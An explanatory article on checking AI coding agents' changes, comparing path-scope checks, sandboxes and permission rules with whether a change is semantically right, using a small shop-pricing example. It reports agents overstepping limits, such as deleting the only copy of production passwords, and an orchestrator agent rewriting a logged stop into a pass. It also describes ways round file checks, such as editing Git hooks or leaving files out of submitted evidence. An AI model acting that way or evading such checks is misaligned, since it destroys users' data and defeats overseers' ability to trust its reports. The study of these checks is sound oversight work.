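# Checking that an AI agent's code change does what the task description asked

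## The task, the code change and a worked example

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. A person describes the task in ordinary language, often as a bug report, and the agent returns a set of edits to an existing program. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the edits, and that should depend on whether the edited program does what the person asked for. The list of files the agent touched is the easiest thing to inspect, but it isn't enough to determine this. Developers can also run tests, compare the program before and after the edits, use mathematical proof, or read the code, but each of these methods can fail in its own way.

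Coding agents went from research papers to everyday products in about a year. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of agents, such as configuration files and co-author lines. In February 2026 they found traces in an estimated 22 to 29% of the projects. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), repeated the search in April and added projects begun after late August 2025. It estimated that 72 to 76% of the new projects had traces, compared with 26 to 33% of the older ones. A trace shows only that somebody used an agent at some point, not that the agent wrote much of the code.

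### Repositories, functions, tests and diffs

Developers keep a program's files in a repository, which GitHub compares to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. Programmers divide the code in these files into functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. Code in any other file can call a function by name, so editing one function can change what happens in files that nobody opened.

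A test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Developers collect tests and rerun them after each round of edits, often automatically.

The edits an agent submits make up a change, or patch. The diff lists the change line by line, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added line. It shows how the program's text has changed, but the reader has to work out how its behaviour has changed.

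### From request to accepted change

Many tasks begin as an issue, GitHub's word for a suggested improvement, task or question attached to a repository. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, point out that people used to write bug reports for human maintainers, but now an agent often uses the report as its task description. They labelled the text of 500 issues by the kind of information it contained. Their labels include "observed behavior", which is what the program did, and "expected behavior", which is what the reporter thought it should have done.

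The agent works through the task in a loop, which Robbes and colleagues set out step by step:

1. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the task description.
2. The harness searches the model's answer for requests to use a tool, for example to open a file, edit it or run the tests.
3. It carries out those requests, in some set-ups only after a person has approved them.
4. It adds the results to the record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model.

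The loop ends when the model answers that the task is finished, but that answer is weak evidence by itself. Bruno and colleagues ran a simple agent 8,649 times on bug reports, using three models that newer ones have since surpassed, and counted 3,068 failures. The agent hit the step limit in 820 of the failed runs. In another 2,075, about two-thirds of the failures, it submitted a patch that failed the benchmark's tests, so the work looked complete from the outside.

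An agent's edits usually reach the project as a pull request, a proposal to merge edits from a branch (a parallel version of the repository) into the main version. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a current product that works this way. The agent works in a temporary environment, where it explores the code, edits it on a single branch and runs the tests. It can then open one pull request for the task, which human reviewers take over. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible outcomes: the reviewers approve the change and it goes into the main version, they reject it, or they ask for revisions and the change is reviewed again.

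The pull request may well include new tests. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of an agent with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java projects. About 60% in each group changed test code. So an owner who lists the files an agent may edit has good reason to include a test file.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) divides the delegation of software work into four parts: the task; the authority, meaning the files the agent may modify and the commands it may run; the work package, meaning the edits and any evidence the agent returns; and the acceptance context, meaning who reviews the work and by what criteria. People seldom write all of this down. They leave it to the wording of the request, the repository's permissions and the reviewers' habits.

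### Three questions about a change

Three questions about an agent's code change are easy to confuse: whether the agent edited only the files it had permission to edit, whether the program now behaves as the task description requires, and whether that behaviour is what the person wanted. A change can do well on one and badly on another.

The question about files is whether the agent was allowed to change them. A path-scope check compares the files changed with the files permitted, but does not examine what the edits do. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) includes a comparison with Progent, a system that enforces such permissions while an agent runs. Progent's policies governed which files the agent could create, update or delete, but could not prevent every unwanted edit inside a file the agent was allowed to update. An agent can also get the target functions right but edit other functions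 or files unnecessarily, an error that *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels "right code, extra place".

A code change is semantically correct if the changed program does what the task asked and otherwise behaves as before. Task descriptions rarely state the second requirement. For example, someone who asks for a discount does not add that the shipping rules should stay the same, because any colleague would assume it.

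Intent is what the person who set the task wanted, including what they left unsaid. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Another might return 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both have removed the duplicates, and only the person who asked can tell which result is right. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does.

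Engineers distinguished behaviour from intent well before coding agents existed. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification establishes that a product meets its requirements, and validation establishes that it does what the customer intended in the setting where the customer will use it. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

### The shop

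One small example task illustrates all of the checks. A shop counts money in whole cents, so 100 euros is 10000. Its program consists of three short Python files, and s stands for the sum of an order before any discount.

```python
# pricing.py
def exceeds(a, b):
    return a > b

def total(s):
    if exceeds(s, 10000):
        return s - s // 10
    return s

# invoice.py
from pricing import exceeds, total

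def print_invoice(s):
    print("Goods", s)
    if exceeds(s, 10000):
        print("Discount", s // 10)
    print("To pay", total(s))

# shipping.py
from pricing import exceeds

def free_shipping(s):
    return exceeds(s, 5000)
```

`exceeds` returns true when its first input is strictly larger than its second. `total` calculates what the customer pays. The expression `s // 10` divides `s` by ten and drops the remainder, so the discount is 10% rounded down to a whole cent. The other two files import `exceeds` from `pricing.py`. One uses it to check whether to print a discount line on the invoice, and the other to check whether to ship for free.

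The owner gives a coding agent this task description:

> Orders of 100 euros or more should get 10% off. An order of exactly 100 euros gets no discount.

The first sentence of the description states what Bruno and colleagues call expected behaviour, and the second states observed behaviour. In the second, "gets no discount" is the owner's report of a fault; read as a rule, it would contradict the first sentence. The description doesn't suggest a fix, and suggested fixes were the kind of information most strongly associated with success in their study. The owner also permits the agent to edit `pricing.py` and its test file, `test_pricing.py`.

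For an order of exactly 10000 cents, `exceeds(10000, 10000)` is false because 10000 is not larger than itself, so the customer pays full price and the invoice prints no discount line. An order of exactly 5000 cents also misses free shipping, but the owner has not complained about that and may well want it.

In this example, the owner wants the discount to apply to every order of 10000 cents or more and to no smaller order. The invoice should show a discount line whenever there is a discount, and shipping should stay as it was.

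### Four candidate changes

Candidate A stops using `exceeds` in `total` and writes the comparison out. Its diff is short:

```diff
 def total(s):
-    if exceeds(s, 10000):
+    if s >= 10000:
         return s - s // 10
     return s
```

An order of exactly 100 euros now costs 90 euros, as it should. But `invoice.py` still calls `exceeds`, so this customer receives an invoice that lists goods at 10000 and an amount to pay of 9000, with no line explaining the difference. The change satisfies a narrow reading of the task description, since the order did get 10% off, but the owner would still consider the job half done.

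Candidate B keeps the call and lowers the threshold, so that `total` tests `exceeds(s, 9900)`. That would work if the shop dealt only in whole euros, where more than 99 means at least 100. But the shop counts cents, so B wrongly discounts all 99 sums from 9901 to 9999. For example, a customer pays 89.55 euros for an order of 99.50. A threshold of 9999 would have made the price right for every order, but the invoice would still have been wrong at exactly 10000, because B, like A, doesn't change `invoice.py`.

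Candidate C changes the shared function `exceeds` to return `a >= b`. This is the smallest of the four edits, adding a single character, and it fixes both the price and the invoice. It also gives free shipping to orders of exactly 50 euros, because `shipping.py` calls the same function. The diff contains no reference to shipping. Kamalı and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty of code review, in which reviewers may easily spot an obvious error in the edited lines but find it much harder to predict side effects in distant parts of a program.

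Candidate D leaves `exceeds` unchanged and writes `s >= 10000` in both `total` and `print_invoice`. The price is right for every order, the invoice matches it, and shipping does not change. D is the only candidate that does the whole task, but it edits `invoice.py`, which the owner did not permit.

| | Price at 10000 | Discount line at 10000 | Price at 9950 | Free shipping at 5000 | Only permitted files |
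|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10000 | no | 9950 | no | – |
| Candidate A | 9000 | no | 9950 | no | yes |
| Candidate B | 9000 | no | 8955 | no | yes |
| Candidate C | 9000 | yes | 9950 | yes | yes |
| Candidate D | 9000 | yes | 9950 | no | no |
| What the owner wants | 9000 | yes | 9950 | no | yes |

The task is technically possible within the owner's list of files. An agent could edit only `pricing.py`, rewriting `exceeds` so that it treats the threshold 10000 differently from every other number. The shop would then behave correctly, but the function would confuse anyone who read it later. A careful human programmer would probably ask the owner for permission to edit `invoice.py`.

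The example is meant to distinguish these cases, so each candidate goes wrong in a different place. It is not evidence of how often agents produce such changes. Schmalbach's experiment also used small tasks, and its automatic checks detected no such problems in 64 runs with two Claude models. Every change passed acceptance checks hidden from the agents, and no agent edited a file outside its list.

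## Checking which files the agent touched

A short program can check whether the agent edited only the two files the shop owner permitted. Finding out which files changed is harder, because agents, people and background programs can all alter files in ways that the usual tools don't list.

### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Record the starting state. Most projects use Git, a program that stores successive versions of a repository, each called a commit. The checker can note the current commit, or it can take an inventory of every file. An inventory may hold each file's size and modification time, or better, a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents.
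2. List the files. The agent may edit permitted files, must edit required files (a test file, say, if the owner insists on a new test) and must leave protected files alone.
3. Find the changed files, either from the diff against the starting commit or by taking a second inventory and comparing it with the first. New and deleted files count as changed.
4. Match the path of each changed file against the lists.
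5. Accept the change, reject it, or ask a person to decide.

In set notation, a change passes step 4 if three conditions hold:

```
changed ⊆ permitted          every changed file is on the permitted list
required ⊆ changed           every required file has changed
changed ∩ protected = ∅      no protected file has changed
```

The protected list is useful when the permitted list contains a pattern that covers many files, some of which the agent should not change. The owner doesn't need it if they name every permitted file individually.

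CodeClone is a working tool of this kind. According to OrenLab's *Change-control payload semantics*, it keeps lists of allowed, related and forbidden files. If an allowed file already has uncommitted edits, the agent normally can't start, because its edits would get mixed with the earlier ones. If the agent has changed a file outside the lists when it finishes, the outcome is "violated", and the agent has to repair the change or apply again with a wider list.

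Surprisingly, though, CodeClone's scope check covers only the files that the agent submits as evidence, either as a list or as a reference to a diff. If the tool detects other modified files, it can still accept the change and report them as "external changes". They are a reason to refuse the change only in a strict mode. The default makes some sense when several agents share a folder, because a modified file may be another agent's work. But it also lets an agent get past the check by leaving a file out of the evidence it submits.

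### Blocking a write or finding it afterwards

A checker can also block an agent's write to a file before it happens. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that does this for several agents working on one repository. Each agent first declares which files or parts of files it will change and which others it might need to change. When an agent first tries to write to one of the "might need" files, the system checks the request against what the other agents are doing, then either extends the agent's permission to that file or refuses. It blocks writes to anything the agent didn't declare. In a trial meant only to show that the mechanism works, using DeepSeek models on six pairs of tasks, the system granted seven extensions and blocked two undeclared writes.

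Nikolaev's guarantee depends on every write passing through Claim Plane. Some agent programs provide no way to intercept writes. With those programs, Claim Plane can still check the diff afterwards, but Nikolaev calls this guarantee weaker because the agent may write to files directly.

Blocking matters most when the damage is hard to undo. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted every file when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing the folder before and after would have revealed the deletion, but rejecting the change would not have restored the passwords.

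Blocking also stops sensible work. An agent writing candidate D would have to stop at `invoice.py`, and the owner might never see the right solution. A larger study of the same system, also titled *Claim Plane* (2026), points out that blocking needs a procedure for amending the list that distinguishes legitimate growth of a task from unauthorised expansion. Somebody has to look at why the agent wants the extra file, because the list alone isn't enough to make that distinction.

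The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limits into its instructions. Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, calls this enforcement by persuasion, because the model can fail to follow the instructions. He distinguishes it from "front-loaded structure", where people prepare a careful specification and plan but then trust the agent to follow them, and from controls that the agent cannot edit. Hartman's own framework uses controls of this last kind, so he is not a neutral judge, but the distinction is useful.

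Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows. A rule against editing a file covers the built-in editing tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises. It doesn't cover a Python script that opens the file itself, so an agent that can run Python can still change the file.

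Closing that gap requires a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system blocks forbidden writes. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, this boundary holds whatever the command does. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, and the permission rules cover the built-in tools, so an owner who wants a firm limit needs both.

### How the check goes wrong

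Listing every file by name is tedious in a large project, so people write patterns, but the same pattern can match different files in different tools. According to the Git manual, an asterisk matches anything except a slash, so `foo/*` covers `foo/test.json` but not `foo/bar/hello.c`. In *fnmatch*, Python's standard module for matching file names, the slash has no special meaning, so `foo/*` covers both. An owner who tests a pattern with one tool and enforces it with the other may accidentally permit edits to a whole tree of folders, or block edits that the agent needs to make.

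The matching rules can differ within one tool. OrenLab explains that CodeClone compares changed files with the allowed list literally, so an entry such as `docs/**` permits nothing. It uses Python's pattern rules for the forbidden list.

Misreading where a path starts can also cause mistakes. Claude Code's rules treat `/Users/alice/file` as a path from the project folder, so a rule that forbids edits there does not protect the file at that full path. A bare file name matches at any depth, so permission to edit `pricing.py` would also cover `old/pricing.py`.

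Some checkers only test whether a path begins with a permitted folder. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses this test but also guards against paths that lead back out of the folder. Without that guard, `docs/../shipping.py` would pass as a file in `docs`, although the `..` leads back up to the shop's shipping rules. Symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, cause a similar problem. Claude Code checks both the link and the file it points to.

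Even perfect matching will miss files if the list of changed files is incomplete. A guide by the software vendor Graphite warns that `git diff` leaves out untracked files, which are new files that nobody has told Git to track. The command `git status` lists them but, according to Git's manual, leaves out files that match an ignore pattern. Projects use these patterns to hide clutter such as build products, and usually keep them in a file called `.gitignore`. Git also reads patterns from a file inside its `.git` folder, and an agent could add a pattern there without it appearing in the diff.

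Git hooks are more dangerous. A hook is a small program that Git runs automatically when somebody commits or uploads code. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to reviewing an agent's work, warns that hooks also sit in the `.git` folder and never appear in `git diff`. If an agent edited both `pricing.py` and a hook, the diff would list only `pricing.py`, and the hook would run on the owner's computer at the next commit. Docker recommends inspecting the hooks separately and taking special care with build files and editor settings, because they can also run code.

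An inventory of the whole folder avoids many of these problems, but it has its own limits. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a set-up in which a main agent, the orchestrator, gives a second agent, the executor, tasks that each come with a list of files. Before each round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. After each block of tasks, it takes another inventory and compares it with the one from the start of the round. The round should stop if a file has changed that wasn't listed for any task so far.

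This check covers only the output folder. The executor wrote temporary files and downloads elsewhere, and Abdo and Brom know about them only from the executor's own reports. The check also records only net changes. In one project, the executor created a folder and then deleted it, which left no difference between the inventories.

The comparison is also cumulative, so it can miss edits made during the wrong task. Suppose the shop's owner sets two tasks in one round, and the agent may edit only `pricing.py` in the first and only `invoice.py` in the second. If the agent edits `pricing.py` again during the second task, the check doesn't flag the edit, because the file is already on the combined list. Taking a new inventory before each task would fix this, as long as the checker compares changes only with that task's list. Abdo and Brom also suggest comparing hashes of the files' contents, because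 their check raised alarms when another program changed only a file's modification time.

### What the check has found in practice

How often agents are found to go beyond their task depends a great deal on how researchers word the request and what they count as a violation. Qu and colleagues call an action overeager if the request didn't authorise it and it either changed something or read a sensitive file. For a pilot, they wrote two versions of each of 76 harmless scenarios, identical except that one included a statement of what the user consented to. They ran Claude Code on both versions with three models. To find violations, they applied fixed rules to hashes of the files before and after each run, a log of shell commands and the agent's own record of its tool calls.

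| Model in Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions, limits stated | Out-of-scope actions, limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% of runs | 17.1% of runs |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A plain statement of the limits helped with every model, even though the model could ignore it. The typical benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. The difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied the wording, the files and other features of the scenarios.

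The result also poses a problem for test designers, because a test that spells out the limits measures whether the agent follows them but gives little evidence of whether it can work them out for itself.

In a follow-up paper, *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four agent programs with five models, running each of the 20 combinations 500 times. They found overreach in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5, and the choice of agent program explained more of the variation than the choice of model. All five models are older than the current leading ones.

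*SNARE* calls its figure of a fifth an elicitation rate, and it doesn't show how often agents overreach on ordinary tasks. The method does extra runs on the kinds of scenario that have already produced overreach, and adds text or files that nudge the agent towards it. Besides specific violations, *SNARE* counts any run that leaves a file added or deleted, even if the user would have been happy with the change. The same comparison ignores edits to existing files, so it would miss candidate D's edit to `invoice.py` unless a separate rule covered that file.

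OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in the earlier study's main benchmark of 500 scenarios and in 42.8% of runs in the later study. The agent and model were nominally the same, so I would attribute most of the gap to the later study's broader definition and the choice of scenarios, which the researchers also suggest as likely causes of the higher rates.

 

Developers often set other limits, such as the order of the work or what the agent must report. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) attached 2,836 such constraints to 358 tasks from real repositories and tested ten models in two agent programs, 19 combinations in all. Simple rules decided many cases, such as whether the changed paths were on a permitted or forbidden list, and a language model judged the rest. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the agent program Cline, met 70.1% of the constraints but passed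 every scored item on only 19.0% of the tasks.

The second figure sounds worse than it is, because each task had nearly ten scored items on average and the best combination passed 69.0% of all items. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed a task of average length in full only about 3% of the time. Limits on which files to change and how much to change were also among the easier constraints to meet. Across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, agents met 66.6% of these limits on average, against 41.0% of constraints on reporting. Agents still broke about a third of the scope limits, even though they had them in writing.

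Abdo and Brom offer a view of the check in daily use. They examined nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects from September and October 2026, some of them software and some of them books or research documents. The agent was Claude Code, running almost entirely on Claude Opus 5 where transcripts survive. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 block checks:

- Six came from a program that synchronised the folder with cloud storage.
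- Three came from the orchestrator, acting on the users' requests or with their authorisation.
- One came from a verification command that rebuilt files its task hadn't listed.
- One came from the executor, which ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left some cache files behind.

Most of the alarms therefore had little to do with an agent exceeding its task. The orchestrator still had to respond to them, but the check stopped the round in only four of the 11 cases. In another case, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change it to a pass, which failed only because the script edited the wrong row. The orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, so 11 is an undercount. One would expect this from enforcement by persuasion, where the model that has to obey the rule also runs the check.

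The study can't show whether the file lists kept the executor within scope, because it had no comparable runs without them. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and were its only users.

### The verdict on the four candidates

For the shop, the check correctly handles all four candidates: it accepts A, B and C, which change only `pricing.py`, and rejects D because of `invoice.py`. A pass shows only that every file that differed between the two recorded states of the watched folder was on the list.

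Rejecting D is also correct under the permissions, but here the problem is the list itself. Zhu and colleagues had five engineers audit a sample of their constraints for defects, including limits that exclude files the task needs. The engineers judged 94% of the sampled constraints feasible, so even carefully prepared limits sometimes block the task. The shop's list nearly has this defect, since an agent can complete the task within it only by writing a very odd version of `exceeds`.

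If the checker passes D to the owner instead of rejecting it, the owner can read the reason, add `invoice.py` to the list and accept the change. The checker doesn't flag the other three changes, so nothing prompts the owner to ask why an order of 99.50 euros now gets a discount, or why an order of 50 euros now ships for free.

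## Why the right files do not show the right change

Adding `invoice.py` to the owner's list would let candidate D pass the path-scope check, but A, B and C would still pass. A version of D with 9000 typed in place of 10000 would also pass, even though it discounts every order from 90 euros up. A better list can keep the check from rejecting correct changes, but the check can still accept wrong ones with any list.

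### The argument

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. A path-scope check works out its result from the names of the changed files and the owner's lists. If two changes touch the same files, they get the same result.
2. A right change and a wrong change can touch the same files.
3. So the check must either accept both, and let a wrong change through, or reject both, and turn away a right one.

Only the claim that a right and a wrong change can share their files needs an example. Candidate C edits `exceeds` in `pricing.py` and is wrong. The rewrite that treats 10000 as a special case edits the same function and is right:

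```python
def exceeds(a, b):
    if b == 10000:
        return a >= b
    return a > b
```

Both `total` and `print_invoice` pass 10000 as the second input, so an order of exactly 100 euros now counts as large enough. `free_shipping` passes 5000 and gets the same answer as before. A checker that has only the name `pricing.py` can't tell this rewrite from candidate C. It also can't tell a discount from a surcharge, which an agent could introduce by typing `s + s // 10` instead of `s - s // 10`.

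A stricter owner might require edits to both `pricing.py` and `invoice.py`. The check would then reject A, B and C, but it would still pass the version of D with the wrong threshold, and it would now reject the rewrite of `exceeds`.

With the owner's original list, all four combinations are possible:

| | Does what the owner wants | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted files | The rewrite of `exceeds` above | Candidates A, B and C |
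| Another file as well or instead | Candidate D | An edit to `invoice.py` alone that prints a discount of 1000 while the customer still pays 10000 |

Passing or failing a file-scope check therefore does not prove that a change is semantically right or wrong. A pass could still be useful evidence if correct file scope and semantic correctness occur together often enough in practice.

### How effects reach files that nobody edited

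Candidate C changes the shipping rule without editing `shipping.py`, because `free_shipping(5000)` calls `exceeds(5000, 5000)`, which now computes `5000 >= 5000` instead of `5000 > 5000`.

An edit to a function can affect that function and every function that calls it, directly or through others. In the shop, all the other functions call `exceeds`, so an edit to it can affect the whole program. `print_invoice` gets the last line of the invoice from `total`, so candidate A's edit to `total` changes that line too.

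This is also why file permissions inside a large program protect less than they appear to. The permissions discussed in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* still let an agent change a function's signature (its name and inputs) in any file it was allowed to update, which can break code that calls the function anywhere else in the program.

Software tools can list the callers of an edited function, and the owner would benefit from checking that list. It shows where effects may appear, but not whether anyone wants them. Candidate C affects the invoice and the shipping rule by the same route, but the owner wants only one of these effects.

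Files can also affect each other without function calls, for instance when a program reads its settings from a separate file. A reviewer may approve a single file, such as the script that puts a new version of a program into service, even though running that script makes the computer read many others. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) traced these other files in 20 public repositories and examined 5,251 past commits. In 542 commits, developers had changed at least one file that the run reads. The approved file stayed the same in 296 of them (54.6%), so a check on that file alone would have missed those changes.

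The share depends heavily on the sample. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose repositories where the approved file leads to others. The count covers changed files, not changed behaviour, so some of these commits may have altered only a comment.

Hossen's demonstration on a copy of one repository gives clearer evidence. The approved file held the rules for deciding how many people must approve a risky change, but the number was in a settings file. Hossen changed that number from 1 to 0. The approved file stayed byte-for-byte identical, but the project's own code now reported that high-risk changes needed no human approval.

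### Right files with wrong changes, and the reverse

Researchers have found both kinds of mismatch in experiments on real repositories. They usually compare an agent's files with those in the reference patch, the change the project's own developers made for the same task.

*Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 511 tasks in repositories of code that describes electronic circuits. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 38.6% of them. In 22.9% of its failures, it had edited every circuit-code file that the reference patch changes but still got the fix wrong.

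The researchers then gave the agent the developers' list of files in advance. Its success rate rose only to 39.9%. The agent solved 120 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 113 it had previously solved. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between runs. Zou and colleagues point out that the list doesn't indicate which line to change or how, and that the agent tended to treat it as an instruction to edit something in each file.

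Results for ordinary software are similar. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.2% of issues when they told it which files and functions to edit, and 85.0% without this information. With the weaker model GPT-OSS, the system in *BLAgent* (2026) ranked a correct file first almost 80% of the time, but only about 38% of the repairs succeeded.

An agent can also leave out a file that the task needs. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set 120 tasks that each required coordinated changes in two or three repositories. In one task, Cargo, the build tool for the programming language Rust, had to take over treating compiler warnings as errors, and Rust's own build scripts had to adopt the new arrangement. Claude Opus 5 completed the Cargo part and edited the Rust repository, but it treated the script `bootstrap.py` as a separate matter and did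 not change it. Its work passed Cargo's tests but failed Rust's. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro both included the script in their changes and passed.

A list that only permitted edits to `bootstrap.py` would not have exposed the mistake, because the file could still be left unchanged. A list of files that had to be changed would have exposed it, but only if whoever wrote the list already knew that the script needed changing. Candidate A has the same fault on a smaller scale, because it changes the price but not the invoice.

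The most successful combination of model and tool in the study, GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI, failed 69 of the 120 tasks. In 41 of these failures it had made substantial edits in every repository that needed them, so skipped repositories were not the main problem.

Changes that look correct can also be in unexpected files. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 404 bugs whose reference patches edit at least two separate places in the code. Claude Code's changes passed all the tests for 375 bugs, but edited every file in the reference patch for only 267. At least 108 of the passing changes therefore left out a file that the developers had edited. Some of these may be wrong in ways the tests didn't detect. But as Nashid and colleagues note, equivalent fixes may be in different files, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the change is wrong.

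### A trial of stated file roles

A more informative list might help more than file names alone. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a list they call a Boundary Contract, which gives files one of four roles: the agent may edit the file, may only inspect it, is expected to involve it in the work, or must leave it unchanged. A separate agent wrote a contract for each task, using prepared notes on which files usually change together and what each type of request normally involves.

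The pilot covered 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The tasks included adding a field to a response, tightening a validation rule and changing a calculation. A Codex-based agent attempted each task twice, once with only the request and once with both the request and the contract. A language model drafted an assessment of each change against a prepared record of the required behaviour and tests, and a person corrected the draft. A change was strictly acceptable if it satisfied all of the required behaviour, included the required tests and had no blocking defect or risk of breaking existing behaviour.

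| | Request only | Request and file roles |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly acceptable changes | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Changes with the required tests | 11 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Expected edits left out | 62 | 34 |
| Edits beyond the expected ones | 56 | 22 |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 |

The file roles helped, but 22 of the 40 changes still fell short. Part of the improvement may have little to do with scope, because a contract that lists a test file as required also reminds the agent to write tests. Only 11 of the changes made without a contract included the required tests, so at most 11 could have been strictly acceptable, however good the code was. The reminder can't explain all of the improvement, though, because the share of required behaviour that the changes satisfied also rose, from 43% to 67%.

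Alternatively, the contract may only have helped the agent find the right part of the repository. To examine this, Eun and colleagues looked at the 21 tasks where both runs had edited at least one file in common. In this group, strictly acceptable changes rose from 7 to 11, and edits beyond the expected ones fell from 29 to 9. This suggests that the roles did more than point to a location, but the comparison is rough, because two runs can share one file even when one of them misses three others that it needed to edit.

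The pilot also ran each task only once per condition, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is luck. The roles were advice in the prompt, which the agent could disregard, and the assessments did not run the repository's full test suite. In some of the remaining failures, the contract was too narrow or left out a file that the task needed. In others, the agent reached the right files but couldn't write the logic, which no description of file roles would fix.

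### How much a pass is worth

File scope is still some evidence that a change is right. An agent that has misunderstood a task may well edit unrelated files, so wrong changes probably go outside the permitted files more often than right ones. If they do, a change that passes the scope check should make the owner more confident that it is right. How much more depends on how often right and wrong changes each stay within the permitted files.

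Suppose that 60% of an agent's changes are right, and that 95% of the right changes and 85% of the wrong ones stay within the permitted files. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 changes they give:

| | Right | Wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the file check | 570 | 340 | 910 |
| Fail the file check | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 910 changes that pass, 570 are right, or about 63%, so a pass raises the owner's estimate by three percentage points. A failure is more informative because it lowers the estimate to 33%, but failures are rare, and some of the changes rejected for failing are right.

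Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

```
odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right changes that pass
                                   ÷ share of wrong changes that pass)

                  = (0.60 ÷ 0.40) × (0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 1.68, or about 63%
```

A pass is strong evidence that a change is right only if wrong changes usually edit files outside the permitted list. If just 30% of wrong changes stayed within the list, a pass would raise the estimated probability that the change is right from 60% to 83%. A system that blocks every write outside the list may well prevent some damage, but every change the agent submits will then pass, right or wrong, so a pass leaves the estimate unchanged.

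*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) provides data on a related check, whether a patch covers every file in the reference patch. The data come from agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. SWE-agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, resolved 333 of them, or 66.6%. Its patch covered every file in the reference patch in 307 of the successes and 99 of the failures. Knowing only that a patch covered all of these files would therefore raise the chance that it resolved the issue from 66.6% to 75.6% (307 of 406). On SWE-bench Lite, another selection of issues, the same calculation gives a rise from 56.9% to 60.8%.

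These gains of nine and four points probably overstate what an ordinary path-scope check would achieve. They come from comparing the agent's files with the developers' own solution, which the owner of a new task doesn't have. The comparison also ignored extra files, so it tested whether the agent had reached the necessary files, not whether it had stayed within a permitted set. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer agent that makes different errors would give different numbers.

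Narrow file limits can also prevent damage that requires writing to a particular file. An agent that can write only to `pricing.py` cannot delete the shop's passwords. But the number of permitted files is a poor measure of how far an edit can reach. The shop's other two files both depend on `pricing.py`, so an edit there can affect all three, whereas nothing else in the shop calls `shipping.py`. An owner who wants to limit the consequences of an edit should therefore consider what depends on each file. Narrowing the list also makes it more likely that the right solution lies outside it, as it does for candidate D.

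### What a file limit can settle

Comparing files can settle some questions. If a protected file is byte-for-byte identical before and after the agent's work, everything that depends only on its contents is the same. This is enough to check a licence text, a list of prices or the only copy of some records, and to show that the agent didn't delete an inconvenient test from a protected test file. For the shop, an empty list of changed files shows that the agent hasn't done the task, because the original program charges full price at 100 euros.

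An unchanged code file contains the same instructions, but their effect may depend on other files. In candidate C, `invoice.py` and `shipping.py` are both unchanged, yet both behave differently. The owner can rule this out by showing that nothing the file depends on has changed either. If an agent edits only `shipping.py`, for example, the owner knows without a test that prices and invoices stay the same for every possible order, because neither of the other files imports it or reads data from it. The only exception is that Python lets code in one file replace functions in another while the program runs, so somebody should check that the edit doesn't do that.

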